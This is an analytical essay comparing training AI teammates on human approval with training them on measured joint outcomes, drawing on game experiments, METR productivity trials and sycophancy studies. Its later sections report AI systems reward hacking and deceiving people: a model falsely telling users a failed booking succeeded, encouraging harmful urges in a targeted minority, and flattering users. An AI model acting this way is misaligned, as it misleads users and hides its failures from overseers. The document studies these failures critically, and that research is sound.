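Experienced Hanabi players may have disliked the learned agent because their experience was less useful with it. They rely on conventions, and the agent often failed to act on their hints. One participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Siu and colleagues suggest that experts decide by recognising familiar situations, and that an unpredictable partner makes this knowledge useless. Consistent with this, more experienced players scored higher with SmartBot, but experience did not correlate significantly with scores with the learned agent.

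In the target game as well, people were more likely to choose an agent if they had agreed that "the bot understood my intentions", whether targets were scarce or plentiful. Agreeing that it was competent did not predict their choice in either setting. People understood the intentions of all five agents about equally well, possibly because the AI in this game shows which target it is heading for. The agents differed in whether they seemed to take account of people's intentions.

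A model that used the questionnaire answers predicted 84% of choices when targets were scarce and 81% when they were plentiful. A model that used scores, steals and other measurements predicted 62% in both settings, and guessing would get 50%. Some of the questionnaire model's advantage is artificial, because people filled in the questionnaire immediately before choosing, and someone who has just called an agent fun to play with is likely to pick it.

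McKee and colleagues studied a related impression, warmth, which concerns whether a partner's aims seem to fit with one's own. In their coin game, each coin matches the colour of one of the two players. In the original version, a player earns one point for taking any coin, but taking a coin of the other player's colour costs the other player two points. Each player gains by taking every coin, but the pair does best if both take only their own colour. The players have separate scores, so this isn't a shared-reward task.

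The researchers trained agents to value either their own points alone or both players' points equally. They also made half of the agents clumsy by replacing about half of their moves with random ones. Across three studies with 501 people, participants saw the agents that valued both players' points as much warmer, and the agents that weren't clumsy as more competent. Perceived warmth predicted which agents they wanted to play with. In the study where people chose between playing with the agent and playing alone, each step up in perceived warmth multiplied the odds of choosing the agent by 2.10, which would raise a 50% chance to 68%.

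The participant's own score also predicted preferences, but less well than impressions of warmth and competence did. The score explained 10% of the variation in the choice between the agent and playing alone, while the impressions explained 24% and still improved the prediction when the model included the score. Unexpectedly, in the two studies where people compared agents, they favoured those that seemed less competent. McKee and colleagues leave the explanation open, but competence is no advantage in a partner that is trying to take your coins, and people did prefer the clumsy selfish agent to the steady one.

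This evidence carries over only partly to AI teammates. A selfish agent in this game takes money from the participant, so disliking it is a sound judgement about the outcome. The agents that valued both players' points also produced higher combined scores in training, so people mostly chose the agents with better joint outcomes. Hanabi and the target game are better tests of whether impressions matter when the partner's reward is the team's reward.

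### When score and preference agree

Before their experiment on control, McDonald and Gonzalez ran a smaller one in which 59 people compared a cook trained by ordinary self-play with an adjustable cook whose settings were hidden and left neutral. Each person made two comparisons in each of the five kitchens, after 45-second rounds. The adjustable cook scored significantly higher in four kitchens, and people preferred it in the same four. In the fifth, it neither scored higher nor was preferred more often.

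Other experiments have had similar results. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, most people ranked the highest-scoring partner first. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), which tested 119 people, a new agent scored higher than both older ones, and people found it more fluent and trustworthy than one of them. In *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), a higher-scoring agent also kept favourable ratings for fluency, trust, satisfaction and balance of work.

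All of these compare a new training method with older ones, and a partner that coordinates badly is likely to be unproductive and annoying. For example, a cook that keeps blocking the way reduces the number of soups the team makes and irritates the person. Score and preference mostly diverge when the partners are all reasonably capable, or when one of them, like the Ignorant agent, gets its points in ways that are worse for the person.

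A good result can also improve people's opinion of how the work went. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), participants who won their game rated the cohesion of their team with the AI at 2.82 out of 6 on average, while those who lost or drew rated it at 1.94. The winning teams may have worked together better. If they didn't, then even ratings of the process partly reflect approval of the result, and the influence of people's preferences about the process is harder to isolate than it appears from the questionnaires.

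### How far the findings reach

All five main sources used games, and most of the sessions were short. Participants in the target game spent about 25 minutes on the whole experiment, including about six on the choice between an agent and playing alone. The longest sessions, in the 2021 Hanabi study, lasted up to two and a half hours, and scores were still rising as people got used to the game. Human Hanabi players usually agree on conventions beforehand and discuss the game afterwards, which these participants could not do with their partners. With more games, people might come to prefer a partner that baffled them at first.

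The participants came mostly from online recruitment platforms and a university's subject pool. They played for a few dollars, and nobody suffered if the team did badly. Someone whose job depends on the result may care more about the score than these people did. But that person may also have to answer for the AI partner's mistakes, and so may want more control over it.

Much of the evidence also comes from novices. Siu and colleagues point out that experts are likely to be the first to use AI teammates in serious work, and in their 2021 Hanabi study, experienced players disliked the learned partner more than novices did. If that holds outside Hanabi, experiments with novices will tend to underestimate how strongly experts object to a partner that scores well but plays in a way they can't follow.

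## The arguments for each aim, premise by premise

People's preferences among AI partners often have little to do with the score, but that doesn't settle what designers should train for. A designer who thinks the players in these experiments knew what they wanted has a reason to train partners that please them, while one who thinks the players misjudged their partners has a reason to train for the score and let people get used to them. Each position rests on several premises, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

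### The case for approval

The case for approval has four premises:

1. The team exists to serve the people in it.
2. Those people have process preferences that no score records.
3. A partner that people refuse to use produces no joint outcome.
4. People notice harms that the metric omits.

If all of these premises are true, the people on the team seem to be the best judges of an AI teammate, and designers should train it for their approval.

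Some teams exist for their members, as when two friends play a card game. McDonald and Gonzalez point out that AI-only teams already outperform people at a number of tasks. As that spreads, adding a person will often lower the score. In low-stakes settings, they suggest, the reason to include people may then be to satisfy their preferences, and a partner that scored well by making the activity unpleasant would defeat that purpose.

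Most paid work is different because it is done for somebody else. A hospital employs radiologists for the benefit of its patients, not for the radiologists' enjoyment. Someone who favours approval could reply that the team's members still matter, since they may spend forty hours a week in it. That seems right, but it makes their approval one consideration among several, so it doesn't follow that their approval should decide.

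The experiments support the premise about process preferences well. When Mayer and colleagues asked participants to explain their choice of partner, most of the answers were about teamwork. A critic can accept this and still train on outcomes by building the preference into the score. If people want a fair share of the targets, for example, the designer can subtract points whenever the AI takes a target the person was chasing. But the designer has to know which preferences to include and how much weight to give each one. McDonald and Gonzalez had to choose in advance which of their AI cook's habits players could adjust, and a player who mainly wanted the cook to stay out of the way had no setting for that. Designers can learn of such wishes only from people, though they could ask once, adjust the score, and never use a rating as a reward.

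A more practical concern is that people may refuse to work with a partner they dislike. In the 2021 Hanabi experiment that Siu and colleagues ran at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the self-described experts disliked the learned partner and also gave up on it more often than others did, according to the laboratory. An employer can order people to use an AI partner, but that may not achieve much if they stop trying to cooperate with it.

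However, the risk that people will refuse to work with a partner only justifies as much approval as it takes to keep them working with it. As the example of the driver and her navigator shows, a slightly worse partner that people use can beat a better one that they ignore. But suppose a partner adds 6 points to a task whenever someone uses it, and people use it for 90% of their tasks, so the average gain is 5.4 points. If the designer makes it agree with people more often, use rises to 95%, but the gain per use falls to 5 points and the average to 4.75. Anyone who cares about approval because it leads to use, and about use because it leads to results, should reject the change.

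Refusal also doesn't always call for a different training objective. Ross Allen, one of the Hanabi researchers, suggests that people would trust the learned agent if it could explain its strange moves, even if it made the same decisions. "Our results would totally change", he says. If this hypothesis is right, the agent could gain acceptance without giving up points.

The premise about omitted harms has older support. MacLean, Barnard and Wilson (1985), in *A comparison between performance and preference trade-offs in a data entry task*, compared judging a design by task time, the usual method, with judging it by user preference. Their results suggested that relying on time alone may have hidden drawbacks.

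*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) offers a larger example, from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* gives the main figures. Developers produced 30% more code, but there was no statistically significant increase in finished software. Colleagues had to check the extra code, and the average time to review and merge a change rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days. A manager who counted only lines of code would have seen a large gain and missed the delay, which the reviewers could have reported.

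The same case shows the limits of relying on people to notice harms. A developer could honestly give the AI tool top marks while creating extra work for the reviewers. People are good at spotting harms that reach them soon and have an obvious cause, but much worse at spotting a slow loss of skill or an error that surfaces in another department. The reviewers' complaints are still valuable because the company can use them to decide what to measure next, such as review time.

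People may care how the work is done, refuse to work with an AI teammate, or suffer harms that the outcome measures miss. These are all good reasons to ask them what they think of the teammate, but not to maximise their approval. Only the premise that the team exists to serve its members supports that, and this premise is false of most jobs.

### The case for joint outcomes

The opposing case also has four premises:

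1. People do many tasks for third parties, such as patients, passengers and customers.
2. Researchers can check results, but often cannot check impressions.
3. People misjudge how much a partner helps them.
4. Preferences that people form early may change with experience.

If these are true, designers should train on the measured result and accept that some users will be less happy.

Much work is clearly for third parties, but their interests don't necessarily need a separate score. Patients can rate doctors and passengers can rate drivers, so perhaps designers should collect approval from them instead. That works for what they can see. A patient knows whether the doctor listened, but usually can't tell that the doctor misread a scan until months later, if ever. For results like this, follow-up records protect the patient better than the patient's rating does.

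Being able to check results helps only if someone checks the right one. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, the amount of code and the amount of finished software were both measured, and they gave opposite impressions of the AI tools. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a separate study with a similar gap between code written and software released. Someone who favored optimizing for outcomes might have trained a coding agent on the wrong measure.

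One measurement can expose the weakness of another, but impressions are harder to check. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 about how much AI tools increased the value of their work. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR (2026) compared each person's answers to several versions of the question and found them moderately consistent. But people can be consistently wrong, and METR acknowledges that it had little means of testing whether the answers were accurate, except where it could examine the work itself. Seven people reported at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. METR found public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

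### Developers who felt faster

The best evidence that people misjudge their tools comes from a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR recruited 16 developers to work on open-source projects. On average, the developers had contributed to their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

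Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each of the 246 tasks to either allow or prohibit generative AI. Developers set the list before the random assignment, so they could not look more productive with AI by splitting the work into more tasks. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Their finished work went through each project's normal review.

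The researchers measured the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1,

so a negative value means that AI saved time.

| Source of the estimate | Effect of allowing AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Forecast by economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
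| Measured | +19% |

A task that took 100 minutes without AI would therefore have taken about 119 minutes with it, but the developers' estimate implied 80 minutes. The measured times also came from the developers, who reported how long they had spent on each task, so their reports contradicted their overall impression. The researchers also had screen recordings of much of the work and labelled 143 hours of them in detail.

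The slowdown may be specific to these circumstances. The developers knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add, and only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence for the other ten. They warn against concluding that AI is unhelpful in other settings or that later models would slow people down. For training, the gap between how fast developers felt and how fast they worked matters more than the slowdown, because rewarding an AI for making developers feel fast could have produced a tool that made them slower.

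A defender of approval could fairly reply that developers may like AI tools because they make the work less tiring, and that someone can reasonably accept a longer job in exchange for an easier one. But the developers misestimated how much time they had saved. That error affects approval ratings based on time saved but not ratings based on how pleasant the work was, and a single overall rating doesn't show which basis a developer used.

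METR tried to repeat the measurement with newer tools. Starting in August 2025, it studied 57 developers, including ten from the first trial, on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the raw results in February.

| Group | Estimated effect of AI on completion time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
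| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later estimates suggest that AI had begun to save time, although both intervals include zero. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they were withholding some tasks from the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others declined to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. The developers' preference for AI therefore made the experiment unreliable as a test of whether that preference was justified.

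This weakens the premise that results can be checked, at least for tools people won't give up. METR has since changed its method. In its pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), every participant had eight hours of working time to make the same AI training script run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, which reduced the problem of refusal but also means the pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with having none.

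Also in November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The two figures measure different things, and a large gain for each person can be a much smaller one for the company if work is held up elsewhere. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the staff's ratings as very weak evidence, partly because staff had put little effort into them.

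### How often preference and performance agree

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have compared preference with performance for decades. Their results look contradictory. Nielsen and Levy analysed 57 studies and found that in about three-quarters of them people preferred the system with which they performed better. Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, found only a weak connection. They obtained the raw data from 73 studies published between 2003 and 2005, and calculated these correlations:

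| Measures compared | Correlation (r) |
|---|---|
| Speed and satisfaction | 0.196 ± 0.064 |
| Accuracy and satisfaction | 0.164 ± 0.062 |

On these figures, people's speed accounts for about 4% of the variation in their satisfaction, and their accuracy for about 3%. The link between score and rating in the 2025 Hanabi experiment was about as strong once the researchers excluded the random bot.

Both findings can be true because the researchers measured agreement differently. Nielsen and Levy worked from published results and could only check whether preference and performance favoured the same system overall. Hornbæk and Law used individual people's data wherever they could. Suppose 100 people try two systems, work slightly faster on average with the second, and 55 of them prefer it. Nielsen and Levy's method would count this as a study where preference and performance agree, even though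 45 people prefer the system that is slower on average.

A designer who has to choose one version for everybody can therefore put some trust in the preference of a large majority, which usually, though far from always, points to the version that works better. One user's preference is a much weaker guide to what works best for that user, which is a problem for an AI teammate that adapts to each person's ratings.

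Hornbæk and Law also report that people's perceptions of something generally did not correlate with objective measurements of it, so the METR developers' mistake was not unique to AI. However, their studies covered ordinary software. A partner that acts on its own gives people more to like or dislike apart from the result, which could further weaken the link between perception and measurement.

Bailey (1993) concluded from this kind of evidence that designers should separate preference from performance and work on one or the other, because there is usually no time to optimize both. In his view, the only way to ensure acceptable performance is to test it.

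### Preferences that change with practice

The rising scores in the 2021 Hanabi experiment suggest that people might dislike a good partner at first but come round later. If so, a designer who trains on first impressions will discard that partner too early. The timing of the ratings can also matter. *The Difference of Preference versus Performance Can Differ*, a study of methods for finding information, reports that the gap between people's preferences and their performance could differ depending on whether ratings were collected during a task or afterwards.

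But preferences can also change for bad reasons. People might stop objecting to a partner that overrules them because they have given up, or because they have lost the skill to do the job without it. Designers could also dismiss any complaint by saying that people will get used to it. They can use this premise responsibly only if they test it, for example by deciding in advance to ask the same people again after three months and to measure how well they work alone both times.

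The METR trials suggest that early measurements can go out of date, just as early preferences can. Developers who believed in spring 2025 that AI was saving them time were wrong, but by the end of the year similar developers may have been right. The models had improved and people had had more practice, and the data can't separate the two effects. A designer who withdrew the tools because of the first trial would have followed the measured outcome but may have lost the later benefit.

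### A card game and a cancer scan

Suppose a woman plays Hanabi with an AI partner. The team averages 15 points with partner A and 18 with partner B. She knows both figures and still prefers A, because B's hints baffle her. Her preference settles which partner she should have, because she isn't mistaken about anything and nobody else has a stake in the game.

The same woman works as a radiologist and shares each day's scans with an AI that clears the ones it is confident are healthy and passes her the rest. Together they miss eight of every hundred cancers if the AI is partner A and five if it is partner B. She knows these figures too, and prefers A because B interrupts her with many more borderline scans. This time her preference doesn't settle the matter, because choosing A would leave three more of every hundred patients with cancer undiagnosed.

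| Premise of the case for approval | Card game | Scans |
|---|---|---|
| The team exists to serve its members | True | False, since it exists for the patients |
| Members have process preferences | True | True |
| Members may refuse to work with a partner | True | True, or they may comply half-heartedly |
| Members notice harms the metric omits | True | True of harms that reach them |

I have given her full information in both cases so that misjudgement plays no part. What changes is who the team is for.

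High stakes make a wrong choice of AI partner worse, but two other cases suggest that they don't determine whose choice it is. A climber who plans a solo route with an AI may risk his life, yet if he understands the odds, his choice of partner is largely his own business. A translator who works with an AI on a customer's restaurant menu risks very little, but the translator's enjoyment still doesn't settle which partner to use, because the customer is paying for a good menu.

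The radiologist's dislike of B is still worth investigating, because it is evidence about the outcome and she may know something that a short trial missed. If the interruptions wear her out, she may start skimming the borderline scans, and B's advantage could disappear after a few months. The hospital should then measure missed cancers over a longer period, or limit how many scans B can send her in an hour.

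### Whose approval counts

So far "approval" has mostly meant the approval of the person working with the AI, but a team may include several such people. *Beyond Partner Diversity* tested an AI cook with two human teammates at once. Two people can experience the same partner quite differently. If one rates it 7 out of 7 and the other 3, the average is 5, the same as if both had rated it 5. A partner trained to maximize the average rating could learn to help one of them at the other's expense.

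The differences are sharper between users, employers and the public. Suppose a company gives its call-centre staff an AI partner that handles part of each call. Staff prefer a version that takes over the angry callers, managers prefer one that ends calls sooner, and customers would choose one that takes twice as long but solves the problem.

Each group knows something the others don't. Staff know how exhausting a shift is, managers know what the company can afford, and customers know whether their problem went away. It seems reasonable to let each group's approval decide matters that mainly affect that group, and to treat it as evidence on other matters. Under that rule, staff could reject a partner that made their shifts unbearable, but they couldn't choose A over C on the customers' behalf.

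People tend to be generous with resources that aren't theirs, which is one reason to keep these judgements separate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their AI coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its staff. OpenAI estimates that the agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The researchers may be right about what the agents are worth, but the colleagues they would trade away might have answered differently.

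METR ran into a similar problem when it asked the workers in its survey how much pay they would give up to keep AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of their salary. METR considers this weak evidence of what the tools are worth, chiefly because the value of an employee's extra output goes to the employer. It recommends also asking managers or productivity researchers, who are used to making this kind of decision. That may improve the estimate of what the company gains, but it doesn't help estimate the effect on customers, because managers have no special ability to speak for them.

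Members of the public have the weakest position, because they often don't know that an AI teammate affects them and can't opt out, whereas a call-centre worker can at least resign. This is an argument for protecting outsiders with a minimum standard, such as a limit on the rate of missed cancers, and letting users and employers choose among the AI teammates that meet it. No individual patient would have a veto, so outsiders couldn't block anything useful, as critics may fear, but somebody, usually a regulator or professional body, has to set the limit.

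Training on joint outcomes still leaves the question of whose approval counts, because someone has to choose the outcome. Average call length is a joint outcome of the staff and the AI, and version B does better on it. The measure reflects customers' interests only if it includes whether their problems were solved, and the company has no strong reason to include that if customers can't easily go elsewhere.

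Outsiders also need information before their approval means much. Faster AI development at Anthropic affects many people who don't work there, and METR's assessment was a chance for them to learn how much the company's researchers and AI models achieve together. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, which may well be a good one, was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. Because of the redactions, outsiders who approve of the pace or object to it have to rely largely on METR's judgement.

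## How training on approval goes wrong

A person's approval can be a bad training signal even where it should decide which AI partner she gets, as in the Hanabi example. Training a partner to raise her rating can raise the rating without making the partner suit her any better. AI researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the AI scores well on the training signal without achieving what the designers wanted the signal to measure.

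Suppose a developer rates the work of a coding agent. She reads its summary and tries the new feature, but she doesn't check every changed line or test unusual inputs. A reward model trained on her ratings learns to predict high approval for clear summaries and features that work the first time, but it can't learn to penalise faults that never affected a rating. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever behaviour has the highest predicted approval. If a confident summary raises the prediction more than fixing a rare fault does, the agent drifts towards confident summaries.

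Some of the agent's summaries happen to leave out faults, and training reinforces the habit because those summaries score better. This can happen even if nobody wants it and the agent has no intention to deceive.

### Ten units of effort

A small model shows when this happens. Suppose an AI has 10 units of effort to divide between real quality, q, and appearance, s. The rater can see a share v of the quality (a number between 0 and 1, not the approval function v(o) used earlier), and each unit of appearance adds 0.6 to approval:

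approval = v × q + 0.6 × s, with q + s = 10.

Only effort spent on quality (q) improves the joint outcome. Moving one unit of effort from appearance to quality changes approval by v − 0.6, so training on approval pushes all effort into quality if v is above 0.6 and into appearance if v is below it.

| Share of quality the rater sees (v) | Approval if all effort goes to quality | Approval if all effort goes to appearance | Real quality after training |
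|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 6 | 10 |

If v is 0.5 and the AI starts by splitting its effort evenly, its approval is 5.5. Training raises approval to 6 but lowers real quality from 5 to 0. A designer who looks only at approval will conclude that the AI has improved.

The all-or-nothing result comes from assuming that the tenth unit of effort achieves as much as the first. If returns diminish, so that approval is v√q + 0.6√s, the split with the highest approval puts 10v² / (v² + 0.36) units into quality. That is about 4.1 units when v is 0.5 and 5.8 when v is 0.7. This version is probably more realistic, and it is less alarming, since some effort goes into quality even when the rater sees only half of it. Both versions undervalue appearance, because a clear summary can be useful to the developer.

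### From a simulated hand to a chatbot's users

Reward hacking of this kind turned up in early work on human feedback. OpenAI's *Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), a post about research by Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object while people judged it on video. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. People judged honestly, but they couldn't see the gap between the hand and the object from the camera's angle.

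A mistake like this is easy to correct once somebody notices it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether training on human feedback (RLHF) produces mistakes that people don't notice. They distinguish an output's correctness, a person's judgement of its correctness, and the training reward, which imitates that judgement. An output that earns a high reward without convincing people does limited harm, because people will reject it when they see it. It is more worrying if people's approval rises with the reward while correctness stays the same.

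They trained one language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on people's general preferences between chatbots. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because people in their pilot study usually checked programs with a few simple tests. Then 35 experienced readers, who could see the passage, had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program.

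| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs people accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and still made more errors, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Some of the wrong programs passed every test a student wrote. They also had fewer helper functions and were harder to read, so the students depended more on their tests. When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, correctness improved and the model misled people far less often.

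Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the experiment's code. According to their full post on ICLR Blogposts, the reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The code also shortened the passages given to the model in training so much that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text.

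The critics then reran the version with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the reward model and the language model, switched to a newer language model that could read it, and let that model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they withheld the missing text again but kept their other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human judges or rerun the other two versions. According to their post, Wen's team considers the limited information a realistic part of the design because human evaluators often lack information too.

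The critique casts doubt on the size of the effect but not on the mechanism. In the effort model, a reward model that can't see the passage has a v close to zero, which predicts what Wen and colleagues found. Their figures for the questions show what happens when the training signal can't detect quality, and developers who give a reward model the relevant text should expect much better results. The critique applies less to the programming result, because its reward came from running the programs. Even there, the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged the dense style that people found hard to read.

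Ordinary users often see less than a paid judge would. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Carroll also worked on the critique of Wen and colleagues, in which the critics accept that training on user feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

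In one of the simulations, a user asks an assistant to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to respond badly when the assistant mentioned the error. After a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, to talk them out of the trip, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong. Before those rounds, the model had been through ordinary safety training and showed almost none of this behaviour.

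In a second simulation, users told the assistant about a harmful urge, such as wanting to take drugs, and only 2% of them rewarded it for encouraging the urge. The assistant learned to recognise those users from cues in their background information and encouraged them, while it gave everyone else sensible advice.

The effort model shows how this can raise approval. Suppose v is 0.7 for 98% of users and 0.5 for the rest. An AI that treats everyone alike gets its highest average approval, 6.96, by putting all its effort into quality. If it can tell the two groups apart, it can put all its effort into appearance for the 2% and raise the average to 6.98. Average quality falls only from 10 to 9.8, so a test that averages over all users would barely show the change. Williams and colleagues found something similar with standard tests for sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering people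 at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. The model that misled only 2% of users scored no worse than it had before training.

The users were language models following the researchers' instructions, and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the study can't show how often real users reward such behaviour. It does show that a model can learn the behaviour even when only a small minority of users reward it.

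The best-known case involved real users. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

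Before the release, the new version did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because users seemed to like the model. It was therefore checking the effects of training on approval partly by measuring approval, which would have risen whether the model had become more useful or more flattering.

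### How people rate assistants that agree with them

OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account can't show how much people like being agreed with. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on this question with 1,604 people. In the more realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant. For half of them, the assistant affirmed their actions about as often as commercial models do, and for the other half it did not affirm them.

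People who talked to the affirming assistant rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. Some of the harm falls on the other person in the conflict, who doesn't rate the assistant.

Sycophancy is already common. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did. When Reddit readers agreed that a post's writer was in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

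People also choose agreement when they can compare it with the alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people described a personal problem and discussed it briefly with three unlabelled assistants, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged their views. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. The reasons that most set this group apart were that their choice understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice, so their preference was largely about the conversation rather than the advice. The remaining 45.4% chose an assistant that didn't flatter them, so designing only for the majority would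 overlook many users.

In a three-week study with 1,364 participants, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned some people to a sycophantic assistant for all 12 sessions. These people consistently rated their conversations as more helpful than people with a neutral assistant did, and they increasingly felt that the assistant understood them. But they ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale. The conversations were about questionable plans, such as ending a friendship, so agreement was probably more harmful than it would be in everyday use.

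An assistant can lose approval by resisting pressure. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of the same language model. The objective version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, the baseline had no special instructions, and the other two were instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. All four scored between 53% and 54.4% on ordinary knowledge questions, but they differed greatly when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer.

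| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Improvement in people's writing (5-point scale) | Words people added when revising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 0.34 | 14.7 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 0.29 | 8.9 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 0.32 | 6.7 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 0.24 | 8.8 |

The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, people rated the objective version below the baseline by about 0.8 points for respect, 0.6 for satisfaction and 0.5 for trust. They did not rate the sycophantic versions higher than the baseline, which already agreed with users most of the time. So training for approval may reach a point where more flattery no longer raises ratings, but the model will already have lost a good deal of accuracy by then.

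In a separate study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the versions. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions, even though people with the objective version added more. The designer of an email assistant could therefore have chosen the version people rated most highly without a measurable loss in quality. However, a language model graded the emails, and the task may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

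Naveed and Fain's experiment also can't show whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the assistant expressed it. If they disliked the tone, a more tactful assistant might regain their approval and stay as accurate. The researchers measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so nobody in the study knowingly preferred a wrong answer.

Evidence from real use is consistent with the experiments. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to look for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could lead people to believe false things, or to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. But among more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these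 three effects got a thumbs-up more often than average.

These ratings cover whole conversations, and we don't know how the same users would have rated a different reply. People who hand over a decision may be grateful for the help. But if they had disliked handing it over, their ratings should have been lower. Their ratings were higher, so a model trained on them would get more reward for such conversations.

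Some people notice flattery and object to it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed 3,600 Reddit posts and their comments about ChatGPT. One user who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up tested it with deliberately weak business ideas and found that it endorsed them all, like a "yes man". Others, particularly people who were isolated or dealing with trauma, wanted affirmation and said it helped them. The start-up user could see the problem because they already knew the ideas were bad, which few people asking for advice know.

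### What a teammate would learn

Most of this evidence comes from chatbots that answer questions or give advice. An AI teammate also takes actions, many of them out of the person's sight, so it can hide more failures. The closest case to a teammate is the booking assistant, which did part of a shared task and learned to conceal that its part had failed.

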